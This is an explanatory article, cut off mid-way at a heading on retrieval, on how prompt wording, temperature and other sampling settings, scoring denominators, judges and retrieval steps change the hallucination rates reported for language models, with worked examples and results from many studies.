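# How sampling settings, retrieval and adversarial prompts change measured hallucination rates in language models

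## What a hallucination rate measures and what the evaluator has to choose

A hallucination rate is the share of a language model's answers, or of the individual claims in them, that a judge finds false or unsupported. The judge may be a person, a computer program or another language model. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, and independent testers use them to rank models. Each rate comes from one test, in which the evaluator chose how to word the prompt, whether to supply documents, how the model should pick its words and how to score the replies. If another evaluator puts the same questions to the same model under other settings, does the hallucination rate change, and does the model keep its rank?

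### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A selection rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. No step checks the text against a record of facts. The correct tokens get high probabilities if training has firmly linked the question to its correct answer; otherwise, the probability is spread over many plausible continuations, and the model still produces one of them.

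OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces many errors to this kind of training. The training text has no labels marking sentences as true or false. Spelling follows regular patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, they got three different titles, all wrong. An evaluator who asked only once would have recorded one wrong answer without learning that the answers varied.

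A model can also abstain, by saying it does not know or by declining to answer. Evaluators differ widely in how they count abstentions.

### False, unsupported and invented answers

A factual error is a false statement about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. An unsupported claim is one that the supplied or cited source does not back up, whether or not it is true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, a date missing from the reference text. Fabrication is a specific answer about something that does not exist or that the documents do not contain. In *HalluLens*,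 a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked models about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, so any description of its stock is a fabrication.

An answer can be true even when the source document doesn't support it. Bang and colleagues imagine a document saying that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a user who asks where, according to the document, the games were held. "Paris" is true, but the document supports the false answer "Mars". Some evaluators mark true answers as failures for this reason. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test in which small models received passages with a planted false name. The scoring treated any answer as a failure, even one that matched the reference answer, because the test was whether the model would detect that the passage was unreliable.

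A claim can also cite a real source but misstate what it says. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that cites the right paper for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, but describes the questions as time-sensitive. The paper requires answers that do not change over time. A judge who checks only that the source exists would pass this claim, so catching the error requires reading the source.

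### Whether hallucination and factual error are the same thing

Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence, and then to summarization, where even a true fact counted as a hallucination if it wasn't in the source document. Researchers widened the term once models began to answer questions without a source text. OpenAI now uses it for "plausible but false statements", while Alansari and Luqman use it for text that is either inaccurate or unsupported.

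Bang and colleagues object to the wider usage. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's input or training data, and they treat factuality, meaning agreement with the world, as separate. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the most recent Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is false, since Paris hosted the games that summer, but it agrees with the training data, so they class it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. One of their reasons is that the remedies differ. Abstaining more often reduces a model's hallucinations without adding knowledge, whereas up-to-date documents supply new information. Another is that judging factuality requires an outside authority, which people may dispute, while the training data and the input are fixed.

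This distinction affects which tests count as measuring hallucination. Bang and colleagues classify TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, as a test of factuality, because a model may have learned the misconceptions from its training text. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, computes a "hallucination rate" from the same benchmark but warns that it does not capture every type of hallucination.

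The narrower definition is hard to apply because developers rarely publish their training data, so an outside evaluator cannot check answers against it. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Fan and colleagues accept the definition but point out that an answer that contradicts a Wikipedia article may still agree with training data from another source. They therefore ask models to cite sources and check the claims against those. In practice, the judge in the short-answer part of *HalluLens* compares each reply with a reference answer drawn from a Wikipedia page, much as a judge in a factuality test would. Evaluators using either definition would probably mark the same replies wrong on settled facts. They disagree about outdated facts and often-repeated errors, so a benchmark with many of either will yield a different rate under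 each definition.

Liu and colleagues suggest that evaluators state which body of information counts as true and which source takes priority when two conflict. Readers would then know what a given rate refers to, even if they still disagreed about what "hallucination" means. Liu and colleagues also allow a verdict of "unknown" for claims that nobody can check, but Bang and colleagues count unverifiable short answers in one test as hallucinations because every question in it has an answer. An unverifiable answer could therefore raise the rate under the second rule without changing it under the first.

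### What the rate is a share of

Evaluators who agree about every answer can still report different hallucination rates, because they may divide by different totals. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 30 | 20 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% (30 of 100) | 20% (20 of 100) |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 33% (30 of 90) | 33% (20 of 60) |
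| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% (30 of 40) | 33% (20 of 60) |

Model Y looks somewhat better, no better, or far better, and nobody has changed a single answer.

The share of all questions that a model answers with a hallucination measures how often a user should expect a wrong answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) uses this measure and classifies every response as aligned with the reference description, hallucinated or abstained. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave aligned responses to 38.80% of its questions. Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%, entirely because Llama abstained more often.

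The percentage of attempted questions that a model gets wrong measures how far a user can trust an answer once the model has given one. Bang and colleagues use this rate for PreciseWikiQA, the short-answer test in *HalluLens*, whose 5,000 questions a language model generates afresh from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 4%. Of the answers they gave, 48% and 45% were wrong, which makes the two models look about equally reliable. Calculated from the published figures, wrong answers make up about 8% of all questions for Llama and 43% for GPT-4o, and about 9% and 91% of the questions each model did not answer correctly. GPT-4o also answered 53% of the questions correctly, against 9% for Llama, a difference that none of the three rates shows.

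The least intuitive of these measures is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, which includes abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, defines its hallucination rate this way and also counts partly correct answers in the denominator. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for healthcare, uses a similar definition. A model that never abstains and never gives a partly correct answer scores 100% however much it knows, unless it gets every question right. The rate therefore reflects a model's readiness to guess more than its knowledge.

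The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking within a single experiment. *$S^3$* (2026) reports SimpleQA results, including raw counts, for four variants of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Sub variant has the highest hallucination rate as a share of attempted questions, 81.3%. But it also abstained most often, on 675 of 4,326 questions, so the counts give it the lowest rate as a share of all questions, 68.6%, compared with 74.5% to 80.1% for the others.

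Current models also rank differently depending on the measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives abstentions zero. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that the model gained 7 points on AA-Omniscience over its predecessor, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise records fewer abstentions than for Mythos 5, with more right and more wrong answers and almost no change in the net score. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much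 a wrong answer harms the user.

For long replies, the evaluator also has to choose whether to measure errors per claim or per response. Fan and colleagues split replies into separate claims and report the share of checkable claims that fail. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of four models, gives both rates. OpenAI o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o per claim, with 12.7% of claims incorrect against 12.9%. It did slightly worse per response, with 22.0% of responses containing at least one major incorrect claim against 20.6%.

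Evaluators also differ over what they count in the numerator. *HalluScore* (2026) uses "hallucination" only for an unsupported real-world fact and calls any other incorrect output an error. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a model's score from 100 and calls the remainder its hallucination rate, so the rate also includes faulty reasoning and failures to follow formatting instructions. If abstentions score zero, this formula gives 40% for X and 60% for Y, the two models in the table, and X now looks better.

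### The parts of an inference setup

The inference setup is everything an evaluator fixes besides the model and the questions. Its parts act in this order:

1. The prompt wraps the question in instructions, and an instruction to abstain when unsure can turn wrong answers into abstentions.
2. Retrieved material, meaning documents or web pages placed in the prompt, can supply a fact that the model lacks or mislead it with a false one.
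3. Sampling settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, can change which of several candidate answers comes out.
4. The number of runs matters because a single run records whichever answer came up, while a majority vote over several runs may settle on another.
5. Answer extraction, the step that finds the final answer or the separate claims in a reply, can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format.
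6. The judge applies a standard, and a stricter one fails answers that a more lenient one would pass.

Şenol measured the effect of changing the prompt. Eleven models answered 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, first with an instruction to reason before choosing, and then with a series of prompts that told each model to list the information it needed, rate its confidence in each item, and answer only if the average rating reached 0.90. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, a drop of about a third. But the models answered only 87.6% of the questions with the second method, and among answered questions the error rate fell from 13.1% to 10.3%, a drop of about a fifth.

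Answer extraction explains only a small part of the improvement. In the first condition, Şenol scored 51 malformed replies out of 8,987 as wrong, which accounts for roughly 0.6 of the 13.1 percentage points. For the longer series of prompts, Şenol put malformed replies in a separate category and did not count them as wrong. This difference in scoring would matter in a comparison between two models half a point apart.

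The published score on the original AA-Omniscience test depends on several such decisions. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to give only the answer and say that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The test is closed-book, so the model receives no documents or tools. They ask each model every question once and justify this with ten repeated runs on a sample of models, in which the net score barely changed. They use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the replies because its grades agreed with human grades better than those of the other models they tried.

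The grading rules settle cases on which reasonable judges could differ. If the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library, "1.5" counts as incorrect. If a company's profit was 28 million dollars, "28.1 million" counts as partly correct, so it is included in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not the numerator. A response counts as an abstention if it disclaims knowledge of who first proposed a thought experiment but suggests two names, one of them right.

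## How temperature and other sampling settings change the rate

A model's token probabilities start out as scores. Temperature is the number T in the formula that turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token i and $p_i$ is its probability. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's unadjusted probabilities. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scores, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to the leading ones, and raising it does the reverse. Raising each T = 1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same probabilities as the formula. At T = 0.5 this means squaring each probability before rescaling.

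The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so programs use greedy decoding at that setting, taking the most probable token every time. Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability, so the most probable token at T = 0.2 is still the most probable at T = 2, but by a smaller margin.

Two other settings discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both rescale the probabilities of the remaining tokens and draw from those. Unlike top-k, top-p keeps fewer tokens when the model strongly favours one.

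### A worked example

In this example, a model answers two questions with one-token answers. On question A, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and two wrong answers 0.25 and 0.15. On question B, it gives the right answer 0.3 and two wrong answers 0.5 and 0.2. The last column shows the error rate for a test with three questions like A for every four like B.

| Setting | Wrong on A | Wrong on B | Wrong overall |
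|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| T = 0.5 | 19% | 76% | 52% |
| T = 1 | 40% | 70% | 57% |
| T = 2 | 53% | 68% | 62% |
| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | 29% | 63% | 48% |

Raising the temperature makes the model less accurate on A, where its most likely answer is right, and more accurate on B, where its most likely answer is wrong. The effect on the whole test therefore depends on the mix of questions. Here the overall error rate is 57% at both T = 0 and T = 1, although the error rate rises from 0% to 40% on A and falls from 100% to 70% on B. An evaluator who compared only the two overall rates might wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect.

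Top-k with k = 2 lowers the error on both questions compared with plain sampling at T = 1, because the answer it discards is wrong in both cases. With k = 1, top-k becomes greedy decoding, and the error on B is 100% again.

At very high temperatures all three answers become equally likely, so the error on either question approaches 67%. The limit is 67% only because the example has three possible answers. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point, so a real model writes nonsense at such temperatures.

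*Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) reports that the number of plausible responses ChatGPT gave when writing code hardly changed with temperature. At higher temperatures, ChatGPT produced plausible code for some tasks that it otherwise failed every time, but it succeeded less often on the easier ones.

### Confident errors under repeated sampling

On question B the model favours a wrong answer only moderately, but real models can favour one much more strongly. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to factual questions that models had given under greedy decoding with an average token probability of at least 0.95. They picked 1,000 of these confident errors at random from two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and drew ten new answers per question at each of several temperatures.

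| Temperature | Same wrong answer, Mistral | Same wrong answer, Qwen | Right answer, Mistral | Right answer, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

As the temperature rises, the original error is replaced mostly by other errors. Adding top-p sampling (p = 0.9) at T = 0.7 changed each figure by less than one percentage point.

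The persistence figures at T = 1 are lower than the models' confidence implies. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.95, it should repeat a four-token answer about 81% of the time. Huang and colleagues may count an error as persistent only if most or all of the ten samples agree. That would change the figures in the first two columns, but right answers would still be rare in the last two.

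The temperature formula helps explain why sampling so rarely produces the right answer. In Mistral's confident errors, the first token of the right answer scored on average about 9.8 points below the leading token. A gap of that size makes the leading token roughly 18,000 times as likely at T = 1, and still more than 130 times as likely at T = 2. But the gap varied widely, and resampling has a real chance only when the right answer is already near the top. For questions from TriviaQA, which mostly concern well-known subjects, the right token was among the top five in 46% of Mistral's confident errors and 56% of Qwen's. For PopQA, which covers more obscure people and works, the shares were 21% and 28%.

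This test included only questions that the model got wrong at T = 0, so a higher temperature could not have made the result worse. It covers questions like B but none like A. An evaluator therefore cannot use it to determine which temperature gives the lowest hallucination rate on a mixed set of questions.

### Factual-nucleus sampling and its successors

Researchers in the early 2020s treated randomness as a cause of false statements. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had models of 126 million to 530 billion parameters continue short prompts. They measured the share of named entities (such as people, places and dates) in each continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 did worse than greedy decoding at every model size. With factually correct prompts, the largest model's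 error rate was 33.3% under top-p sampling and 20.9% under greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding also made the models repeat themselves. In one example, the largest model repeated the same sentence about lung cancer diagnoses until it reached its length limit. Repetitive text contains few new claims, which may explain some of greedy decoding's advantage.

Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise. They reasoned that randomness does little harm at the start of a sentence, where many continuations could be true, and more harm towards the end. "Samuel Witwer's father is" commits the model to nothing, but the next few words can make the sentence false. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks p as a sentence goes on:

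$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

Here t is the position of the token in the sentence, λ sets how fast p shrinks, and ω is the lowest value p can reach. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the model draws its first token from the top 90% of the probability and its fifth from the top 59%. It reaches the 30% floor at the twelfth token. When a new sentence starts, p returns to 0.9.

With these values, factual-nucleus sampling gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model an entity error rate of 42.1%, close to the 39.9% of greedy decoding and well below the 52.4% of ordinary top-p. The model's repetition score was 7.1%, compared with 33.1% for greedy decoding and 0.2% for top-p. Lee and colleagues also trained the models further on specially prepared Wikipedia text, which lowered the error rate more than the sampling method did. For the largest model, this training alone cut the error rate under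 top-p from 33.3% to 18.3%, and switching to factual-nucleus sampling lowered it to 14.5%.

Later methods alter the scores themselves, with uneven results. DoLa compares the scores from a model's final layer with those from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose scores rose between the two. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) describes a variant that decides at each token whether to make this comparison. In tests on nine models writing code, it reduced references to non-existent software packages by up to 6.5% in Python and 5.6% in JavaScript relative to greedy decoding. DoLa itself made some models worse, including Qwen2.5-Coder. Huang and colleagues tried 24 configurations of this kind on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers. Among configurations that preserved at least 97% of the right answers, the best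 corrected only four more answers than it made wrong.

### Thirty-five models at four temperatures

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest experiment on temperature and hallucination. Roig used about 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on questions about documents in the prompt. Every configuration ran eight times at each temperature of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Roig tested all 35 models with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000.

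Roig used a program to fill a database with invented entities and their relationships, then write documents from it using templates. Because the right answer to every question was known in advance, a program could score the replies without a human or a language model as judge. No model could have seen the documents in training.

The questions fall into groups that test different failures. Some ask for a fact from a single document, and Roig calls accuracy on these "grounding". Some require the model to combine several documents, for example by counting or adding. Others ask about an entity that appears in none of the documents, or about a detail that a particular document lacks. The fabrication rate is the model's error rate on this last group.

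Models differed enormously on that measure. The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate at any temperature, next to its best grounding score.

| Model | Grounding, 32K | Fabrication, 32K | Fabrication, 128K | Fabrication, 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.2% | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
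| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% | 30.6% | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

A model that is good at finding facts can still fabricate others. Llama 4 Maverick found facts about as well as DeepSeek V3.1, but fabricated more than four times as often at the shortest document length. Document length also had a large effect. GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from 7% to almost 70% as the documents grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens.

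Temperature had a much smaller effect. Roig compared temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and T = 0 gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of them (60%). At the shortest document length, a model's accuracy typically differed by about 2 percentage points between its best and worst temperatures, although the gap reached 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B and 8.8 for Llama 3.2 3B. On questions that required combining documents, the gap reached 10.6 points for Qwen 2.5 32B at 32,000 tokens.

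For fabrication, at least one of the three higher temperatures had a lower rate than T = 0 in 48 of the 90 combinations, or 53%. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero "can actively *increase* hallucination rates for the majority of models". This overstates the result, because the count compares one setting with the best of three. If temperature made no difference, T = 0 would have the lowest rate about a quarter of the time by chance, and it did so 47% of the time. The count refutes the rule that T = 0 is always safest, but it does not mean that an evaluator who picks, say, 0.7 will usually see less fabrication.

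The sizes of the differences support the same conclusion. Roig lists each model's fabrication rate at the temperature with the best accuracy, and its lowest rate at any temperature. At 32,000 tokens, the median difference between the two is 0.2 percentage points, and the largest is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of this may be due to hardware instead of temperature, since Roig also chose the best hardware in each case. Two servers with the same type of chip gave fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6% for Qwen3 235B-A22B at T = 0. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 6.4% of the time on one platform and 14.4% on another, and Roig suspects that different versions of the software running the model caused the gap.

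Temperature had a large and regular effect on how often the model failed by repeating itself until it hit the length limit. This happened most often at T = 0.

| Model | Document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 200K | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 128K | 5.07% | 4.02% | 2.21% | 0.33% |
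| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 200K | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200K | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32K | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 128K | 2.96% | 1.22% | 0.42% | 0.37% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200K | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 128K | 1.00% | 1.51% | 1.88% | 0.05% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 128K | 0.42% | 0.27% | 0.03% | 0.08% |

GLM 4.7 had the largest ratio, with replies that ran on without ending 48 times as often at T = 0 as at T = 1, though fewer than 3% did so even at T = 0. Under greedy decoding, once repeating a phrase is the most probable continuation, the model always repeats it, which makes another repetition even more probable. Random sampling can break the loop. Whether an endless reply raises the hallucination rate depends on whether the scoring program counts it as an error, an abstention or a missing answer.

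Roig tested only open-weight models, only in English and only on documents made from templates. The temperatures also stopped at 1.0.

### Larger effects, and none

Several other studies have varied sampling settings, and their results range from no effect to a steep rise.

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared five decoding methods on 37 models from five families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods, greedy decoding and beam search, are designed to produce probable text. Beam search develops several partial answers side by side and keeps the most probable ones. The other three methods were plain sampling from the full distribution, top-k with k = 40 and top-p with p = 0.95. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA and continued conversations from FaithDial, in which each reply should be based on a supplied text.

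Greedy decoding and beam search generally produced fewer hallucinations, and most of the differences were statistically significant. But one automatic measure of consistency found no significant difference between methods on TruthfulQA, and two measures of similarity in meaning did not follow this pattern on FaithDial. Significance tests over many models can show that a difference is consistent without showing that it is large. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that the measures agreed poorly with one another, so the choice of measure could affect the comparison.

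In *HalluDial*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested models at different temperatures. They gave models a conversation and a relevant passage, asked for the next reply, and had a specially trained judge model check it. The hallucination rate stayed low and fairly steady at low temperatures, then rose suddenly past a certain point. The rise appeared in both the share of replies with a hallucination and the share of conversations with at least one.

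The share of conversations with a hallucination is always at least as high as the share of replies with one, because a conversation gives the model several chances to hallucinate. In the main test, at T = 1, GPT-4o hallucinated in 2.77% of replies and 11.70% of conversations. Conversations averaged about four and a half replies, so if errors were independent, that rate per reply would affect about 12% of conversations. A small rise in the rate per reply would therefore produce a much larger rise in the rate per conversation.

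Studies of computer code conflict more sharply. Programmers rely on packages, collections of ready-made code downloaded from public registries. Language models sometimes refer to packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. Spracklen and colleagues counted invented packages in 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. Higher temperatures often led to more invented packages.

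Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, expected the same for Rust, where packages are called crates, but found almost no effect. They tested four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the hallucination rates varied slightly without a trend (p = 0.49). The rate for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B stayed between 20.65% and 21.10% from T = 0 to T = 5. Differences between models were significant, and larger than any effect of temperature.

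### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the range of temperatures tested. Roig stopped at 1.0 and found small effects. Luo and colleagues found that the rate stayed flat and then climbed steeply. Both results fit the formula, in which a strongly favoured token keeps most of its probability at moderate temperatures, but all tokens become almost equally likely at very high ones. *APILOT* (2024) reports that above T = 1.5, GPT-3.5 often wrote code that would not run in any environment, and the researchers left T = 2 out of their final evaluation. A judge may well count such output as hallucinated, even though the model has stopped making coherent claims.

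The Rust result does not fit this account. At T = 5, a token that leads a rival by 10 points is only about seven times as likely as that rival, and it has thousands of rivals, so the code should be incoherent. A top-p or top-k filter may also have been active. Some programs apply the filter before the temperature. If a token already has a probability of 0.95 and p is 0.9, the filter discards every alternative, and the temperature has no effect. Zheng and colleagues used default configurations in their main comparison of models, so a filter could have been running. Whatever explains the Rust result, two evaluators who both report "temperature 2" may have sampled from very different sets of tokens.

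Longer answers give sampling more chances to introduce an error. Lee and colleagues point out that "Barack Obama was born in 1961" becomes false if one word changes to "1962". If every token carried an independent 1% risk of such a slip, an answer of five tokens would contain at least one about 5% of the time, and an answer of 50 tokens about 39% of the time. This could explain why greedy decoding did so well in their test, where models wrote freely, but made less difference in Roig's, which asked about specific facts. Longer answers are also more prone to repetitive loops, which greedy decoding makes worse, so capping the length of replies or penalising repetition may be enough to change the measured effect of temperature.

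Whether a model must recall a fact or can copy it from a supplied text does not predict if sampling will increase or reduce hallucination. The conversations used by Kulkarni and Luo came with the relevant text, and sampling still made results worse. In Roig's study, which also supplied the documents, T = 0 gave the best grounding score in only 42 of 90 combinations.

A more promising explanation is how developers now train models. After initial training on large amounts of text, they tune a model to follow instructions and produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Huang and colleagues found that this tuning concentrates probability on fewer tokens. They measured the entropy of the probability distribution for the first token of an answer. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Tuning lowered it from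 3.15 to 0.70 in one family of models built on Mistral-7B, and from 3.63 to 1.94 in a family built on Llama 3.1 8B.

Tuning also increased the number of high-confidence errors. On 22,267 questions, five untuned models made between 38 and 104 errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95, while their tuned versions made between 560 and 2,061. When a model gives one answer a much higher probability than the others, moderate changes in temperature seldom alter its answer, whether right or wrong.

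The effect sizes are consistent with this. Lee and colleagues studied untuned models and found gaps of 12 to 15 percentage points between greedy decoding and top-p. Kulkarni and colleagues mixed tuned and untuned models and found a general advantage for greedy decoding. Roig tested recent models, most of them tuned, and found that fabrication rates differed by a few points at most. In the HalluHard test, Fan and colleagues recorded hallucination rates of 60.0% and 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at two different temperatures. Setting the temperature to 0 also made no significant difference in a clinical test with invented details in the prompts. These studies also differ in their questions and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would run tuned and untuned versions of one model on the same questions at several temperatures.

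The way researchers count errors also matters, most clearly in the Rust study. About 45% of the crates counted as invented were real parts of Rust's standard library that the model had referred to incorrectly. The model's most likely way of writing these references is wrong, so the mistake recurs at any moderate temperature. The extraction program may have caused some of the errors. Five of the ten most frequent names consist of a real Rust name with a stray "t" in front, such as "thashset" and "trefcell", which looks like a misread tab character. Temperature would not affect extraction errors either.

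Zheng and colleagues also found that larger models did no better than smaller ones. By contrast, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four languages, including Rust, and found rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower for the larger models in each family. Zheng and colleagues' measure changed with neither temperature nor model size, so it may reflect something other than what the models know about packages.

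Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, shows how much the checking method can affect the measured rate. Churilov repeated the Python and JavaScript study with five newer models and almost 200,000 samples. Early versions of the paper compared package names with a fixed list from 2025. The latest version checks them against the live registries and no longer counts correct references to real packages as hallucinations when the import name differs from the package name. These changes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth for the same output, to between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions. Churilov kept the default sampling settings, so it remains unknown whether newer models still invent more packages at higher temperatures.

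### Reasoning effort and default settings

Many recent models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much working text the model produces before its final answer. That text changes the scores the model gives to possible answers, whereas temperature only reshapes probabilities the model has already computed. In the worked example, no temperature can make the right answer to question B the most probable one, but a useful line of reasoning could. A mistaken line of reasoning could also make a wrong answer the most probable one on question A. Reasoning effort could therefore raise or lower a hallucination rate more than temperature does.

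Reasoning effort can also change how often a model answers. To save money, Churilov ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini at minimal reasoning effort and the other four models at their default settings. GPT-5.4-mini declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, compared with 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its rank therefore depended on the denominator. Its hallucination rate was the highest of the five models as a share of package mentions (5.02%) but the lowest as a share of all samples (2.15%).

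Churilov rightly treats the effort setting as a possible confounder. GPT-5.4-mini ran at only one level of effort, so its many refusals could come from the setting or from the model. Separating the two would require running the same model on the same prompts at a higher level.

Default settings are worth testing because they reflect what most users get. But each developer chooses its own defaults, so a comparison at default settings measures each model together with its developer's choices about temperature, top-p and reasoning. To compare the models themselves, an evaluator has to record those values and, where the developer allows it, vary them.

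## How retrieval and web search change the rate

Retrieval augmentation adds information to the model's input, while sampling settings only select among answers to which the model already assigns some probability. A model that never learned the year of an obscure court case has to guess or abstain in a closed-book setting, but with retrieval it can copy the year from a court record.

### From question to citation

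In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three AI legal research tools and looked for the likely causes of the tools' errors. Many of the errors they give as examples belong to a particular step of the process.

1. The system turns the user's question into a search query. A good query makes a vague question precise, while a bad one looks for the wrong thing. One exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on the law of negligence, but a tool called Ask Practical Law AI fetched articles about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.
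2. A search program compares the query with the documents, either by keywords or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. This can find facts the model never learned. It can also find text that sounds similar but concerns something else. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", the tool Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term.
3. The system selects a few passages. It can discard outdated or irrelevant ones here, but it can also lose the passage that holds the answer.
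4. The system inserts the passages into the prompt, which changes the probability of every token that follows. A passage that states the right answer can make that answer the most probable one, which no change of temperature can do. A misleading passage can do the same for a wrong answer.
5. The model writes an answer and may misread what it was given. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrote that a court had recognised players' rights to their creations in the online game Second Life. The passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.
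6. The system attaches citations, which let the reader check the answer but may point to sources that do not support it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool added citations after writing the text and left out any to overruled cases. The claims most likely to be false would then carry no citation at all.

Older retrieval systems search once before answering. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer systems in which the model decides when to search, reads the results and searches again. A second search can make up for a poor first query, but an early mistake can also misdirect later searches.

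### Three effects on the measured rate

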